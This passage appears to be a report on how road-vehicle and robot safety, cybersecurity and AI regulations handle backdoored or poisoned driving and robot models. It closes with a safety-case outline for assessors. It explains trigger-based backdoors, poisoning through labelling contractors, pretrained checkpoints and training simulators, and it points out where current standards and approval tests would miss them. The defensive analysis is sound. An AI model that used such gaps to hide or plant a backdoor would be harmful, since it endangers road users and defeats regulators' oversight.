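If the lane detector that two traffic cones could mislead caused a crash, a safety engineer would find working hardware, code that matches its specification and a detector that made an error in a rare scene. A security engineer would find no break-in, no flaw in the code and a model file with a valid signature. Both could close the case in good faith without examining the labelling contractor.

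The two fields also treat probability differently. Under ISO 26262:2018, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. Ratings run from A, the least demanding, to D. A potentially fatal steering error that the driver can't correct gets a D if the situation is "driving in a lane". The same error gets an A if the situation is "driving past one upright and one fallen cone", which is very rare. The broader description is correct because the rating concerns where a wrong command is dangerous, whatever caused it. Attackers choose rare triggers on purpose, so an assessor should check that nobody has written the trigger into the situation.

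### What the road-vehicle standards cover

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. For bought-in parts, it requires the manufacturer and supplier to agree who does which safety work, and it sets conditions for reusing existing software. An assessor can use the agreement to find out who checked a purchased perception model. The standard also tells manufacturers to keep communication channels open between safety and cybersecurity staff. Someone who knows that an outside firm labelled the training images can use these channels to warn the people who test the model.

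ISO 21448:2022 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Its term for whatever in a scene sets off the dangerous behaviour, *triggering condition*, also describes a backdoor's trigger well. The standard calls for manufacturers to search for unknown dangerous scenarios, too. However, it leaves out deliberate alterations to a system, and much of its evidence concerns how often triggering conditions occur in normal driving. That frequency doesn't limit the risk from a backdoor, because an attacker can place a trigger, such as a set of traffic cones, whenever they like.

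ISO/SAE 21434:2021 is the corresponding security standard. It requires engineers to list the things worth protecting, work out how someone could attack them, and rate the damage, including harm to people. They also have to assess suppliers and agree who is responsible for which security work. This method suits poisoning if the engineers list the training data, which is largely up to them because the standard prescribes no particular technology. An assessor should ask for the list and check it for datasets, labels, pretrained checkpoints and simulators.

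### Whether ISO/PAS 8800 reaches deliberate tampering

The most relevant safety document for a learned driving system is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. Its scope is the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in the vehicle's AI elements, and these causes don't include deliberate tampering.

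There is a reasonable argument that safety standards cover backdoors. Safety engineers call an error systematic if it has a definite cause, is present in every copy of the product and disappears only when someone changes the design or the process that produced it. A backdoor meets all three conditions. The model's output is also clearly insufficient when the trigger is present. On this reading, a manufacturer that finds a backdoor can't treat it as outside the scope of those standards.

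The counterargument is that a manufacturer following the document might not find a backdoor. The document extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but its list of related publications omits ISO/SAE 21434. Its data chapter covers datasets from safety analysis through design, verification and validation to maintenance, but none of the document's headings mentions security, poisoning or tampering. A team could follow the chapter, find that its dataset is large, varied and accurately labelled, and have no reason to ask whether a supplier had been dishonest. Attacks that keep the labels correct, such as Mirage, would pass such a review.

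The document's scope probably covers a backdoor's effects on the car, but an assessor shouldn't count conformity with the document as evidence that anyone looked for a backdoor.

The document doesn't cover the development of AI elements outside the vehicle or give specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. A model that labels camera images and a world model that generates training video are both outside the vehicle, and either could introduce poisoned data into the policy's training. The final chapter gives the manufacturer some guidance on confidence in development frameworks and tools, but the assessor should ask separately how the manufacturer vetted these models.

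ISO explains that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on what counts as low enough risk, so the document concentrates on how to build an *assurance argument*, also called a safety case, for each project. This helps an assessor because a manufacturer is free to add a branch about backdoors to the argument. ISO's catalogue marks the document for revision, so a later edition may deal with tampering directly.

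### UN Regulations 155 and 156

UN regulations are law in countries that apply them. A manufacturer must get a *type approval*, an authority's permission for a vehicle model, before selling that model there. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cybersecurity. The manufacturer must have a certified cybersecurity management system, which an authority reassesses at least every three years. For each vehicle type, it must also identify and manage supplier-related risks and carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment".

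The regulation has no provision on machine learning or training data. Its annex of threats uses the word "backdoors", but only for ways into a server. Four other entries come closer:

| Threat in the annex | Required mitigation | How it relates to a backdoor in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware or software engineered to enable an attack (27.1) | Cybersecurity best practices in development | Describes a model from a malicious supplier quite well |
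| Software manipulated before an update, although the update process is intact (12.3) | Secure update procedures | Fits a poisoned model delivered in a properly signed update |
| Staff abusing their access to back-end servers (1.1) | Controls against insider attacks | Fits an employee who alters stored driving data |
| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects (32.1) | Measures against unauthorised access | Covers a magnet beside a gearbox sensor, but nobody needs access to the car to put cones on a road |

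The listed mitigations are weak against poisoning. Secure update procedures deliver a poisoned model as reliably as a clean one. But if a listed mitigation isn't sufficient for a risk, the regulation requires the manufacturer to find another that is. The risk assessment must also include any relevant risk, listed or not, so a manufacturer that left out poisoning would have difficulty defending the omission, even though the word doesn't appear in the annex.

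An approval authority can refuse approval if the assessment is incomplete. It must also test vehicles to check that the documented security measures are in place, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. If the manufacturer rated poisoning as low, or never considered it, these tests are unlikely to include a trigger.

The duties that apply after an incident are more useful. Vehicles must log data that helps to detect attacks and analyse them afterwards, and the manufacturer must report on its monitoring at least once a year. These duties help only if someone suspects an attack. If a car swerves beside two cones, the swerve will probably be recorded as a perception error, so the assessor should ask who decides whether an unexplained manoeuvre needs a security investigation.

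According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, so a manufacturer can use much of the same evidence for both.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to keep track of software versions, protect updates against tampering and work out whether an update affects an approved function. A retrained driving model normally reaches the car as a software update, so the manufacturer has to assess it before release, and that would be a good time to repeat the trigger tests. However, the regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to search a new model for backdoors.

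### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States. According to the regulations database GlobalAutoRegs (2026), No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

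The regulation isn't in force yet. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, it was expected to take effect in about a month. But in a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027, when that period ends.

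Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life, demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, and monitor and report on performance after sale. All four requirements are relevant to backdoors. Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data.

At WP.29's March session, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach has advantages against backdoors, since an attacker could easily plan around a fixed list of tests. But it also relies heavily on the safety case's reader thinking to ask about poisoning.

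The draft guidance that accompanies the rules could help an assessor looking for a backdoor. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, assessors run their own confirmatory tests and may choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. They can therefore add objects and manoeuvres they suspect of being triggers to ordinary scenes. Under another proposal for the guidance, if a collision occurred during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, show that it had dealt with the causes before approval. For a backdoored system, "the model misjudged the lane" wouldn't be a sufficient explanation, because the next version might have been trained on the same poisoned images.

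The requirement for credible simulators applies only to test environments, whereas the Daze attack works through the simulator used for training. A manufacturer could therefore train a policy in a malicious simulator, test it in a credible one and still satisfy the requirement.

**Cybersecurity.** Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions cybersecurity and software-update capabilities among the technical requirements. The exact duty is in the regulation itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the guidance, would make any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit reportable, in line with Regulation 155 where it applies. A backdoor found in the model on such a unit would seem to be reportable.

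The UN's public descriptions of the new rules don't mention training data, but a separate UN group on artificial intelligence is working on the subject. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UK and Germany proposed the group in 2025 because approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. It also reports that the group's draft list of risks includes data poisoning, and that the UK has proposed adding poor management of the AI supply chain. In September 2026 the group was still revising its reference document, with a formal version due in June 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* describes its risk-management practices as illustrative, so even the finished version may not create duties.

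The group drafting the driving rules plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A binding rule on training data through these amendments is probably years away.

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to have a safety management system and to report data from vehicles in use. The rules also set criteria for judging simulator results.

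### Industrial and household robots

ISO 10218:2025 has two parts, one for industrial robots and one for the installations that use them. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements where security affects the robot's safety. The standard probably helps most against backdoors by assigning protective functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits, to dedicated control circuits, an approach that predates this edition. If those circuits don't depend on the learned policy, they still work when a trigger makes the policy misbehave. The standard doesn't cover consumer products, so the kitchen robots in many backdoor studies would fall outside it.

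ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, on AI in functional safety, applies to all industries. It classifies uses of AI by what the AI does and by how far existing safety standards can show that the technology is safe enough. ISO notes that ISO 26262 alone is enough for some technology. A large VLA is among the hardest cases, partly because nobody can show that such a model has no backdoor. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. An assessor should check which parts of the series have been published before citing it.

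The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, addresses attackers more explicitly than most safety laws do. Where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. Manufacturers must also identify the software and data critical to compliance and protect them from accidental or intentional corruption.

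It is unclear whether "data" includes training data. A manufacturer could argue that the robot contains only the weights, while an assessor could argue that corrupting the demonstrations corrupts those weights. The regulation also requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is unclear how this applies to a model that stops learning before delivery, and in many robots the policy that could have a backdoor isn't the component that performs the safety function.

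### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the clearest of these laws on poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pretrained components (model poisoning). These two categories cover most ways to plant a backdoor, including through a downloaded checkpoint.

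The article lets the system's provider choose the measures, and the phrase "where appropriate" gives the provider some discretion. The article's general duty of resilience refers to "unauthorised third parties". A labelling contractor is authorised to change labels, though not to falsify them, so a provider might argue that this duty doesn't cover the contractor. The separate passage on poisoning has no such restriction, so the assessor should rely on that passage.

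In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A robot maker should check the amended text to see whether Article 15 applies to its machine directly or through machinery law.

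Article 15 doesn't apply directly to ordinary road vehicles, which remain under the EU's vehicle-approval laws. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A car buyer therefore can't yet rely on Article 15, but a factory that buys a robot arm may be able to from August 2028. Both can already put the same demand into a contract.

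### A safety case for one claim

None of these documents prescribes a test for backdoors, so the manufacturer has to make its own argument. Here is an outline for the claim that *no single trigger leads to a collision*. A "single trigger" is one object, scene, phrase or manoeuvre, however many components it affects. The claim must also specify the vehicle, software version, roads and range of speeds.

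| Branch | What has to be true | Evidence | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | The manufacturer knows every outside source that shaped the model | Provenance records, the supplier list from the security assessment, signed model files | Yes, but records don't prove that a supplier was honest |
| 2. Tried triggers | No object, manoeuvre or phrase in the test set makes the model behave worse than a clean reference | Paired tests in simulation and on a track | Yes, for the triggers in the set |
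| 3. Untried triggers | The model has no other backdoor | None | No |
| 4. Wrong commands | The safety filter prevents a collision whatever the policy commands | Tests with deliberately bad controllers, on the worst road surface and with the longest delay | Yes, if the filter's assumptions hold |
| 5. Obstacle data | The trigger doesn't also hide the obstacle from the filter | Distance measurements that need no trained model, and tests that delete objects from the detector's output | Yes, within the sensor's range |
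| 6. False stops | A stop that the trigger causes doesn't lead to a crash from behind | Braking limits for each speed, tests with following vehicles | Partly, because other drivers vary |
| 7. Operation | Someone notices an activation and withdraws the model | Logs of filter interventions, monitor alarms, stored sensor data | Partly, because monitors miss some triggers |

No current method can fill branch 3, because run-time monitors and longer road tests can both miss a trigger that nobody has tried.

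The case shouldn't depend on branch 3, and it doesn't have to. Suppose that *T* stands for a trigger being present, and that the filter fails whenever it lets the car get into a collision that it should have prevented, including one from a false stop. Then for any policy, backdoored or not,

$$P(\text{collision}\mid T)\;\le\;P(\text{filter fails}\mid T)$$

as long as the only collisions counted are ones the vehicle could have avoided. Branches 4, 5 and 6 are about the right-hand side, so they can support the claim even if the policy has a backdoor. Branches 1 and 2 make it less likely that the filter will ever have to act.

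The probability on the right must be conditional on the trigger being present. A supplier's figure for ordinary driving, such as one missed obstacle in 10,000, doesn't apply if the filter's obstacle detector shares the policy's backdoor. With a learned detector, branch 5 would need proof that the detector has no backdoor, which is the same kind of proof as in branch 3. This is why the table requires distance measurements that don't use a trained model.

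A good safety case also lists what would overturn it. For this claim, the list should include a labelling contractor that worked on both perception channels, an obstacle outside the independent sensor's range, a road more slippery than the filter assumes, and any unexplained filter intervention. Retraining the model invalidates the branch 2 results, so each update should trigger those tests again. The Regulation 156 paperwork is a convenient place to enforce this.

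The security team usually has the evidence for branch 1, and the safety team has the evidence for branches 4 to 6. One named person should be responsible for the whole case. Otherwise, problems that fall between the security and safety standards will also fall between the two teams.

A robot maker can use the same outline with a different claim, for example that no single trigger makes the arm press on a person with more than a stated force. The robot can enforce a force limit using joint sensors, without a camera, so branch 5 becomes easier. Harm that involves no excessive force, such as pouring detergent into a coffee maker, needs a separate claim with its own branches.

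The entry for branch 3 should read "no evidence" and list the triggers the manufacturer has tried. An approval authority can then judge how much safety depends on the filter.
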